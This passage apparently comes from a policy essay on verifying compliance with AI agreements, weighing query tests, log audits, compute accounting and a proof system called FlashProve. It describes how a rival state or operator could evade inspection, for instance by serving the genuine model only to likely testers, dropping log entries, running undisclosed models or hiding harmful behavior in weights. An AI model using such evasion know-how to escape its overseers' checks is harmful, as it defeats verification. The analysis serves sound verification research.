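Query tests cost far less than any of this, often under a dollar each. They need no permission and examine the service that customers actually use. An inspector could run them every day and re-run logged requests only when the results look suspicious.

Ordinary queries can also reveal gaps in the operator's log, even if the inspector can't recognize the model. The inspector can open secret customer accounts, save the replies, and later ask the operator to show that each exchange is in the log. If the operator leaves out 1% of requests at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 such queries will be missing from the log.

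Cankaya's general argument for several layers of checks also supports query tests. A state that wants to cheat in secret has to evade every layer each time it cheats, so even a weak test can add some deterrence if it catches violations that the other layers miss.

The main objection to query tests is that a rival state can defeat them more easily than a reseller can. A reseller that substitutes a cheap model wants to save money, so it can't afford to run the genuine model for everyone who might be a tester, but a state might be willing to pay for that. Query tests also can't check a model that the rival uses only internally, though the rules in Cankaya's draft would cover such models too.

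Even a correct detection might not settle a dispute. The rival could blame a new system prompt, different hardware or chance, and the inspector couldn't disprove this from the answers alone. States are unlikely to rely on such evidence to accuse each other of breaking an agreement.

These objections are strong against using query tests as the only evidence, but weaker against using them to decide what to examine next. If a failed test leads only to a closer look at the logs, a false alarm takes up some of both sides' time and computing power. But the inspector shouldn't re-run fewer logged requests after a pass, since a rival could arrange the pass.

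### What a perfect proof leaves open

If a future version of FlashProve had none of the current limits and every answer from the rival's service came with a valid proof, the inspector would know that the inspected weights produced those answers. But the rival could still run a different model for its own staff, for customers who don't ask for proofs, or in another data center.

To rule this out, the inspector would have to account for the rival's computers as well as its answers. Cankaya suggests comparing the work the hardware could have done with the work in the records. If a group of servers could produce 100 million tokens a day and the verified requests account for 70 million, the inspector needs to know whether the remaining capacity was idle or used for something else. This comparison covers only the computers the inspector knows about.

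A proof also covers only the calculation it describes. The service could rewrite a customer's question before the model receives it, or change the answer afterward. The customer would notice these changes if the proof had to match the exact text they sent and received, but the operator would then have to disclose or commit to any hidden system prompt. The proof still wouldn't show whether the operator also sent a copy of the request to another company, as Anthropic says Xiaomi did.

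A proof also does not show that the weights are safe, because they may contain a harmful behavior that the inspector missed. The rival could use the approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, and every proof would still be valid. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect, because the inspector has to judge what the model's answers are used for.
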